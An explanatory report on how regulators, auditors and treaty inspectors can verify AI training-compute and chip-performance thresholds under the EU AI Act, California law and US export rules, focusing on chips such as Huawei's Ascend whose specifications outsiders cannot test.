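# Verifying training-compute thresholds on AI chips from outside the main vendors

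## What is being verified, and why the chip matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model a portion of data and then slightly adjusts its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Some AI rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act. A developer whose model exceeds that threshold must notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks, among other duties. Other rules count chips instead of operations.

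Somebody then has to check the figure the developer reports. Most methods for checking it were developed on chips from Nvidia, which publishes its specifications and sells to any buyer the law allows. Developers now also train large models on chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and on Chinese chips. Outsiders cannot test the maker's specifications for some of these chips, or even learn who the maker is.

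### Operations, and operations per second

FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training uses. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the operations used in training to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s is then the car's speed. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

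The A100 is an accelerator, a chip built to multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. AI training consists almost entirely of these multiplications, and an accelerator does thousands of them at once. Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job with a different layout. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), the core of an Ascend chip combines a "cube" unit for matrix multiplication, a vector unit for simpler element-by-element work, and an engine that moves data between memories. The cube unit does nearly all the operations that count towards a threshold, but it sits idle whenever the other two fall behind.

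A chip's speed also depends on its number format, which sets how many bits it uses for each number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts Nvidia's H100 at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format FP16 and says that the 8-bit format FP8 typically doubles the rate. A verifier who mistakes one format for the other would therefore typically be off by a factor of two.

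Figures like the A100's 312 trillion are peak throughput, the highest rate the chip can reach in theory in a given format. Real training runs stay well below it, because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. At 40%, the A100's week yields about 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 10,000 such chips would need some 13 weeks to reach 10²⁵. (Utilisation in this sense is different from the share of time the chip is busy. A chip can be busy all day and still run at a third of its peak.)

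With access to the site, an inspector can count chips and days on any hardware, but peak throughput and utilisation depend on the particular chip, its software and the model it is training. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes the Ascend 910C as strong in matrix arithmetic and relatively weaker in vector work and memory bandwidth. The lab therefore gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, and training throughput rose by about 10%. Applying a utilisation figure from Nvidia runs to a chip like this is guesswork. An inspector can instead calculate the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data, which requires no knowledge of the chip, but this relies on details that developers often treat as trade secrets.

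### Why regulators count operations at all

Regulators care about harm, which nobody can measure before a model exists, but developers can estimate training compute earlier. Large runs are expensive, so developers have to plan them in detail. Erben and colleagues think a developer can predict the total compute with high confidence once it has committed hardware to pre-training, the long main phase in which the model learns from general data. Developers make that commitment shortly before the run starts, and long before release.

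The cost of a training run also rises with its compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $7 million and one of 10²⁶ roughly $70 million. These figures include only chip rental for the final run, at an hourly price they call rather optimistic. A high threshold therefore exempts most universities and small companies.

The link to capability is the most important and the most disputed. It rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower error. Lower error tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks, and greater ability with greater risk, but there are exceptions at each step, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They add that compute has an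 advantage over other measures. A developer can tune a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less capable, whereas cutting compute, with the same algorithms, makes the model worse.

The main objection is that algorithms keep improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match an older model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a sixteenth as many. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason, can also improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total compute, though the share can be larger in newer models. Erben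 and colleagues put it at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk had become too unstable to serve as a basis for regulation.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the limit is only a first filter. Crossing it triggers notification and testing, and the safeguards the developer needs should then depend on the test results rather than the FLOP count. This seems to answer the complaint that a limit catches harmless models, since testing can clear them. It helps much less with a dangerous model that stays under the limit, because the filter doesn't trigger any further review of it. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model on other grounds. Erben and colleagues also concede that thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers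 kept their old base models and improved them only through post-training that uses little compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

Because the proxy is crude, a verifier does not need a precise compute estimate for most models. An estimate accurate to within a factor of two will place nearly all of them on the correct side of the threshold. The hard cases are models close to the threshold, which appear to include one of the largest models yet trained on Chinese chips.

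### Chips from outside the main vendors

A non-vendor accelerator is one from outside Nvidia and AMD, the two main sellers of AI chips on the open market. The name is slightly loose, since Huawei sells chips too. For verification, these chips are best sorted by how much an outsider can find out about them.

Google publishes specifications for its TPU and Amazon for its Trainium, and both rent the chips out through their cloud services. A verifier who doubts the stated peak performance can rent a chip and measure its speed. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used both TPUs and Trainium. Ownership is a bigger weakness here than the chip itself. When a developer rents from a separate cloud company, that company's billing records offer an independent check, but Erben and colleagues point out that this check loses value when the developer and the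 cloud provider are closely integrated or the same firm. This applies to Google, which designs the TPU, runs the data centres and trains Gemini.

Ascend has a published architecture and its own software stack, and its users write detailed engineering reports. But few people outside China can obtain the chips, so nearly all the evidence on their performance comes from Huawei and its customers. The list of those customers has grown during 2026. In January, the developer Zhipu said it had trained its image generator GLM-Image wholly on Ascend servers. ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* describes this as the first such disclosure by a major Chinese AI company. China Telecom says it has pre-trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards and is working on a trillion-parameter model.

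On 17 June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. Thirteen days later, the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, reported as the largest of its kind. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, mentions "AI ASIC superpods" (clusters of chips designed specifically for AI) and "millions of accelerator-hours". The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* gives the number of chips as more than 50,000 and notes that Meituan did not name their maker.

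*训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), an account of Meituan's LongCat-2.0 announcement, mentions fault handling in HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. This suggests Ascend chips but does not identify the generation, which a verifier needs to determine peak throughput. The account gives utilisation only as a relative gain of 1.5 times.

The gap matters for LongCat-2.0. Meituan's model card lists about 48 billion parameters active at a time and more than 35 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of training data, which works out to almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. An error that would be harmless for most models could therefore put LongCat-2.0 above or below the EU's threshold, and the hardware calculation that might settle the question lacks its main input.

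One model's training can also span two kinds of chip. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its new model could run on Huawei chips, but The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* cites two unnamed people in the semiconductor industry who say DeepSeek still trained it on Nvidia hardware. In July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described post-training all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a Huawei Ascend cluster. If both accounts are correct, anyone adding up the operations behind the resulting model needs two sets of hardware records, each with its own peak and utilisation figures. The Business Times reported in May that most of the world's leading AI systems still relied on Nvidia.

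### What the verifier has to establish

A developer can break a reporting rule by understating the compute used in a declared training run or by not declaring a run at all. Erben and colleagues treat these two cases separately.

To check a declared amount of compute, the verifier uses the total the developer reported and, if the regulator requires them, the inputs behind it. These figures should agree with one another and with outside evidence such as energy use. Undeclared runs come with no report, so the verifier has to work out who controls enough chips to train a large model and then account for what those chips were doing. Success at one task is little evidence of success at the other, because a developer can report one run accurately and conduct a second one elsewhere.

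Unfamiliar chips make declared runs harder to verify because their peak performance and utilisation are unconfirmed, and undeclared runs harder to detect because there is no paper trail. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could map who owns compute by requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales, but a company that builds accelerators for its own data centres has no such sales to disclose.

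How much of this a verifier can do depends on who it is. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents, which under the AI Act include records of the computational resources used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The regulator can check these records for contradictions, but Erben and colleagues accept that this cannot detect fraud if the false figures are consistent with each other. To confirm the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. A European regulator is also limited by territory, since around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

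A **hired auditor** works under contract with the developer and can get more access to a declared run than a regulator usually does, including to the machines, logs and staff involved. But that access is limited to what the client agrees to, and the auditor has no right to enter a data centre that the client has not mentioned. An auditor's report can therefore be strong evidence about the declared figure but very weak evidence that no other run took place.

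A **foreign state verifying an agreement** faces a counterpart that may be hiding entire facilities and will be reluctant to open its most valuable ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the state first locate the other side's chips, then set aside those that could not support a large training run, and finally verify that nobody is using the rest for one. For finding the chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections of suspect sites, satellite and infrared images, and information from data-centre suppliers and whistleblowers. It also warns that inspections become less effective as developers learn to spread training over many smaller clusters, though whistleblowers could still expose such a run.

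States could also agree to fit AI chips with secure hardware that produces verifiable records of the chips' work, an idea that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops. Those records could confirm how much compute a declared run used without either side trusting the other's paperwork. They would cover only data centres that have the hardware, so a state would still have to search for data centres without it.

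## What the rule counts: operations or chips

Rules on large AI models limit different quantities, so a verifier has to read the rule before measuring anything. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was trained with almost exactly 10²⁵ operations, which is the European Union's threshold and a tenth of California's. The export rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 depends instead on how much chip performance Chinese companies can use in data centres outside the United States, whether or not they train a model there.

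The European and Californian limits are operation thresholds, which apply to a model's training compute regardless of the chips used. The Commerce Department's limit is a hardware threshold, which depends on the type, number or peak performance of the chips. An unfamiliar chip makes the developer's compute figure harder to check under an operation threshold, though the threshold itself doesn't change. Under a hardware threshold, the verifier may be unable to tell whether the rule applies.

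### The European thresholds

Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when the cumulative computation behind it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can contest this presumption. "Cumulative" means that separate phases of training add up, and the Commission has issued instructions on which operations to include.

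The presumption covers only general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of those contains no numerical threshold. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative criterion that is easier to apply. A model meets it if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission settled on the figure after dropping several smaller models from its examples because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

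The 10²³ mark is only a first indication of whether a model meets the Act's definition. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather falls outside that definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model below the mark can still qualify if it is unusually general. So a verifier who has established the compute still has to look at what the model can do. The guidelines also don't bind developers. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

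The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but chose it because compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". That reason concerns the developer's convenience and is little help to an outsider who has neither the developer's records nor its model.

The count also needs a boundary. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model, never offers it in Europe, and uses it to train a smaller "student" model with less than 10²⁵ operations. If the teacher's operations belong in the student's total, the student is over the threshold. Models that developers merge from several trained ones raise a similar question. None of this has to do with chips, but until the verifier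 has an answer, it isn't clear which machines' records are relevant. (Harned doubts that the teacher-and-student route would work reliably, since the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities.)

The threshold can also change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary in response to developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

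### Floating-point and integer operations

A floating-point number consists of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so it can represent very large and very small values. An integer format stores whole numbers within a fixed range and needs simpler circuits. AI chips usually support both, but some, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, offer their fastest 8-bit arithmetic only in integers.

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. The phrase goes back to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report models above the same threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

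Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nine tenths of them in an 8-bit integer format. All of them count under California's wording. On a narrow reading of the EU's wording, only the remaining 2 × 10²⁴ count, so the model falls far below the EU's threshold even though its total is twice that threshold.

The narrow reading is open to challenge, because one could argue that a training step done in integers still "involves" floating-point numbers. Software that trains in integers normally keeps scale factors in floating point and multiplies the integer results by them to recover the real values. The Commission could also avoid the argument by designating the model on other grounds. So far the problem is mostly theoretical, since developers have trained large models mainly in floating point. It would matter in practice if Chinese developers, whose chips have often been stronger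 in 8-bit integers than in 8-bit floating point, moved their training to integers.

California's wording is also easier to verify. An inspector can calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data, but would need the training code or logs to split that total by the format in which the chip stored the numbers.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used the even broader phrase "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples. A verifier should check whether the definitions in later versions of the Act and in Illinois's SB 315 use the same words.

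US export law also briefly had an operation threshold. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a control on models whose developers trained them with 10²⁶ or more operations and keep the parameters private. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. The Commerce Department removed the control in November 2026, in the same rule that introduced its new limit on chips.

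### How export rules measure a chip

The US measure of a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is where the "twice" comes from. With speeds in trillions of operations per second, the formula becomes:

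TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Nvidia's H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format FP16, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives 15,824. In the 8-bit format FP8 it reaches about 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832, the figure that National Law Review uses. The two results are nearly equal because the H100 runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. A seller therefore can't make the chip look smaller or larger by quoting a different format. The formula treats integer and floating-point formats the same way.

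Executive Order 14110 lacked this correction. As Harned recounts, it required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but only about 50,500 in 8-bit, and the order did not specify which to use.

TPP solves the problem only for chips whose speed rises in proportion as the numbers get shorter. Nvidia lists the same 16-bit speed for its B200 and B300, but the B300 is 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic. Exporters have to use the format that gives the highest TPP, so the B300 has a TPP of 54,000 and the B200 has 36,000, even though the two chips are about equally fast for a developer who trains in 16 bits. The same can happen with any unfamiliar chip whose designers favoured one format, so an inspector should calculate the TPP in every format the chip supports.

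The table shows how many chips it takes to pass the limit of 12,000,000 in the Commerce Department's new rule. The figures for named chips come from the National Law Review. The last row is a worked example for a slower chip, with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s in FP16.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
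| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| 400 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 | 6,400 | 1,876 |

The slower chip reaches the limit at exactly 1,875 chips, and the rule applies only above that limit. This count is only as accurate as the chip speed used to calculate it. If the chip's true peak were 500 trillion instead of 400, it would reach the limit at 1,500 chips. National Law Review notes that TPP derives from the manufacturer's own performance claims. If outsiders can't test a chip, those claims may be the only evidence of its speed.

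### The rule of November 2026

American export rules have for years stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but most companies treated renting such chips in a third country as outside those rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that providing computing capacity was a service the export regulations did not cover, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

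*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts these rentals. The Bureau released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others.

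Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all chips in a group. ChinaTalk converted the limit to roughly 760 H100s, while Voice of America reported about 330 advanced Nvidia chips without naming the model. These counts fit the figures in the table above for the H100 and B200, respectively.

The limit applies to the capacity that the listed companies can use, not to the size of the site. A data centre with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese customer without exceeding the limit. An operator can't stay under it by dividing the capacity among several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network.

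Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify whether an operator must combine the access it gives to separate restricted companies. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would have about 7.9 million TPP each, which is under the limit, but 15.8 million together, which is over it. So an inspector who counted every chip correctly might still not know whether the supplier needed a licence.

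A much smaller cluster can breach an older provision. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in one of these countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the Bureau's current view that this always included chips whose main remote user was such a company, with "greater than 50 percent of total compute". This test does not depend on TPP, so a hundred chips could be enough for a breach. "Total compute" could mean installed capacity or hours of use, and the two can give different answers for the same data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable.

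The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. A Chinese company can therefore rent the same hardware in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects the government to revisit this.

### Which chips count towards the total

The rule identifies chips by their export-control category. Morrison Foerster lists category 3A090 (except its entry on high-bandwidth memory), category 4A090 for computers that contain such chips, and some related items. Category 3A090 is based on performance, not manufacturer. The main cut-off is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, with lower cut-offs for chips that have high performance for their area. A Google TPU or Amazon Trainium above the cut-off therefore falls in the same category as an H100.

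As a further condition, a chip that a foreign company designs and makes abroad must be subject to US export law. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule keeps this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. An Ascend chip can therefore come under US law if its production depended on American technology. The Bureau seems to think that it often did. In May 2025, it warned companies that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach US export rules.

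It is less clear whether Ascend chips count toward the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia gives Chinese customers access to 2,000 Chinese-designed chips, each with a TPP of 6,400, and then orders a server with eight H100s for them. The Chinese chips alone total 12.8 million TPP, so if they count, the seller of the server needs a licence. Otherwise the total is about 127,000 TPP, roughly a hundredth of the limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the sum covers "specified" chips, which suggests that only chips subject to US export law count. The data centre's total could then depend on which machines a Chinese foundry used to make the chips, and the seller has little chance of finding that out.

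Export law normally has a *de minimis* provision, which exempts foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, companies can't rely on it here if they know that the product will go to a restricted use. In that case, the rule covers an Asian manufacturer's server that contains Nvidia chips, even if all its other parts are foreign.

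### When the duty depends on the workload

The Bureau requires no licence for compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which product or video to show a user next. In its view, such systems "do not pose the same national security threat". The definition, which Holland & Knight quote, requires the software to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for making these choices. Anyone who relies on the exemption must submit a report online.

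Two data centres with identical chips and the same Chinese customer can therefore have different duties. The inspector can't determine those duties from the number of chips and their TPP alone, and has to find out what the chips were running. Because of the word "exclusively", a single job that trains a language model would take the cluster outside the exemption. An inspector who visits for one afternoon can't rule out that such a job ran at another time in the year.

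A lot of capacity may depend on this exemption. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which operates the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. Recommending videos is central to that business, but ByteDance also trains large language models, and the same chips can do both. ChinaTalk quotes the analyst Chris McGuire, who said that applying the exemption broadly could make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". According to ChinaTalk, the Bureau alone decides how to interpret and verify the exemption.

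How the chips are used can matter even where nobody claims the exemption. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in place can become subject to a licence if the operator later rents their capacity to restricted companies. The rule also applies to some customers with no ties to a listed country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it covers remote access for training or supplying models that go to companies in those countries. It would apply, for example, to a start-up in Singapore that trains a model under contract for a Chinese firm.

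The chip seller has to find all this out by asking the data centre how it screens its own customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use.

### How much training fits under the limit

A hardware threshold limits computing speed, so comparing it with a threshold on total operations requires a length of time and a utilisation figure.

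Dividing the 12,000,000 limit by 16 bits gives a peak of 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and need 3.3 × 10⁷ seconds, about 386 days, to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It would take more than ten years to reach California's 10²⁶ and less than four days to reach the Commission's 10²³.

The 386 days apply to any brand of chip whose TPP comes from its 16-bit speed, but the time also depends on the number format used in training. If the chips train in FP8 at twice the speed and the same utilisation, the time falls to 193 days. On B300s training in 16 bits, it rises to about 579 days, because their TPP reflects 4-bit arithmetic that the run doesn't use. The same legal limit therefore allows training speeds that differ by a factor of three, before any difference in software or chip quality.

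Time makes a larger difference. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s abroad for 30 days is far over the limit, yet at 40% utilisation it gets only about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If it rents 750 H100s for three years, it stays below the limit and gets about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than five times as many. A cluster under the American limit can therefore produce a model over the European one. This is a poor option for a company trying to keep up with the leading laboratories, since a model that takes a year or more to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. The limit restricts fast, large runs, but a verifier shouldn't take compliance with it as evidence that a model is small.

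Earlier American limits were looser. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let some customers buy chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, about 133 times the new limit with both measured in 16-bit arithmetic. It only required that clusters of that size be reported.

### When a new chip appears

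The simplest way to write a hardware threshold is to name the chips it covers. An inspector can then check the model number on the invoice or circuit board without having to trust a speed figure. But the rule won't cover new chips until someone adds them to the list. A rule that names a vendor instead covers that vendor's future chips, but no other vendor's. Neither kind of rule would help with LongCat-2.0, because Meituan hasn't said who made its chips or which model they are.

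A rule based on a performance formula covers new chips without being amended. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) used such a formula to relax its policy on chip sales to China. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, an applicant who meets certain conditions now gets a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X only as examples, so any other chip below both limits also qualifies.

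With a TPP of 20,919, the MI325X passes by 0.4%. The exact specification matters when the margin is that thin, and the January rule requires an outside laboratory to confirm it. This works because the applicant will hand over a chip to get a licence. Huawei has no such reason to submit an Ascend to an American laboratory. A formula therefore applies legally to an unfamiliar chip long before anyone can calculate the result with confidence.

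Companies can also design chips to stay under a formula's limit. After the United States set a limit on the speed of connections between chips in October 2022, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections. A year later the government dropped that limit and adopted TPP.

A regulator can deal with missing specifications by assuming the worst, as the Bureau does with foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. If the designer has neither "approved" nor "authorized" status, the foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the controlled category and is meant for data centres. The November rule left fewer ways to rebut this presumption. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the people who know the chip best, which seems right for chips that outsiders can't test, but it also catches harmless products. ChinaTalk cites a *Financial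 Times* report that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to several Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi. According to Holland & Knight, designers in Israel can't obtain "authorized" status.

A limit can also be set in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the performance of a given group of chips. The unit is easy to grasp and works across brands. ChinaTalk uses it to estimate that the rented clusters on which Chinese developers could train advanced models are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, a figure it describes as "illustrative, not gospel".

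The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, used the unit in a treaty it proposed in 2025. The draft treaty would require monitoring of networked clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster too small to be monitored could hardly complete a banned run. A cluster at the Commerce Department's limit, about 758 H100s, could perform the same number of operations in 39 days.

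Someone has to decide how many H100s each new chip counts as. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP but only 2.3 by 16-bit speed, so it would take five B300s to exceed MIRI's limit under the first conversion and eight under the second. The chip with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s counts as 0.4 H100s under either, so 40 of them would exceed the limit, provided its maker has stated the peak correctly. A treaty that uses this unit has to specify the number format for the conversion. It also needs a default rate for chips whose peak nobody outside the company has measured, or their owners could argue that the limit doesn't apply until someone has.

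## Estimating compute from the hardware

An inspector who knows how many chips trained a model, for how long and at what speed can multiply the figures to get the training compute. The European Commission's guidelines give the calculation as a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the number of seconds they ran. H is the peak throughput of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved.

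Suppose a developer declares a run of 60 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the formula gives 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If someone reads 800 trillion FLOP/s from the wrong row of the chip's datasheet, the estimate doubles to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds the threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommend this hardware-based estimate as the main method for regulators. It is simple, works with any training technique, and requires no details of the model's design or data, which developers guard more closely than chip utilisation. Its weakness is that it counts everything the chips did, so it can't separate out work that the rules exclude unless the developer ran that work on other chips or at another time.

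The guidelines apply the formula to "GPUs or other hardware units", so it covers a TPU or an Ascend chip as well as an H100. They count all operations equally, whatever the number format. Developers may use a different method if they prefer, but the result must be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they have to document their assumptions. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no revision. (A legal update, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, gives the date as 18 July 2026. This may be a misprint for 2025, since the day and month are the same.)

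### Chips and seconds

The number of chips and the hours they ran come from the developer's job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to each task. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company can compare these figures with its own bills. If the developer owns them, an inspector has to count the machines on site.

Developers often publish only chip-hours, the product of the number of chips and the training time. In one worked example, the European Commission took 200,000 GPU-hours from an image generator's model card, assumed a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, and estimated about 10²³ FLOP. Meituan's figure of "millions of accelerator-hours" for LongCat-2.0 is too vague for this calculation.

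Even N can be ambiguous for an unfamiliar chip. AMD's MI250X contains two dies, separate pieces of silicon in one package, and software treats each die as its own GPU. *Democratizing AI* (2025), which measured AI training on three supercomputers, therefore lists the American machine Frontier with a peak of 191.5 trillion FLOP/s per die, half the figure for the package. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two dies. An inspector who multiplies a developer's count of dies by the peak for a package will get twice the correct estimate, or half if the count is of packages and the peak is for a die.

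The duration is similarly easy to get wrong, because large runs are usually interrupted. According to Erben and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run, since logs from every chip would be unwieldy. If the number of chips changes during training, the Commission's method is to calculate compute for each period separately and add the results.

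The utilisation figure has to cover the same hours as L. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes training on Nvidia's B300, gives 21% utilisation once the run had settled but an average of 18% over all executed steps, because training was slow after each restart. Multiplying the 21% by the full duration would overstate the compute by a sixth. Even the 18% is too high if L includes hours when the chips were idle for repairs. The gap between the two figures could well be larger on a new chip with immature software, since restarts are likely to be more frequent.

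### Reading the peak from a datasheet

For a well-documented chip, H is a number in the maker's datasheet. The difficulty is choosing the right one.

Nvidia's chips have a mode for sparse matrices, in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. Nvidia's datasheets list a peak rate for this mode that is twice the ordinary, "dense" rate, but ordinary training doesn't use the mode. For the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the sparse figure is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The chip's dense 8-bit rate is the same, so a reader given only the number can't tell which rate it is. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, marks one chip for which only a sparse figure is public. Half that figure would be a reasonable guess at the dense rate, but the ratio depends on the chip's design.

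Mistaking the number format can also throw off the estimate by a factor of two. An 8-bit operation adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one, but the inspector still needs to know the format to choose the right H. Many runs mix formats. If a chip does 80% of a run's operations in 8 bits at 800 trillion per second and the rest in 16 bits at 400 trillion, its overall peak is 667 trillion per second. Weighting the two rates by their share of operations would give 720 trillion, which is too high because the slower operations take up a larger share of the time. When jobs in different formats share a chip and can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format and accepting an overestimate. For the 10,000-chip run, that rule alone could move the model from below the threshold to above it, so the developer has a reason to keep records by format.

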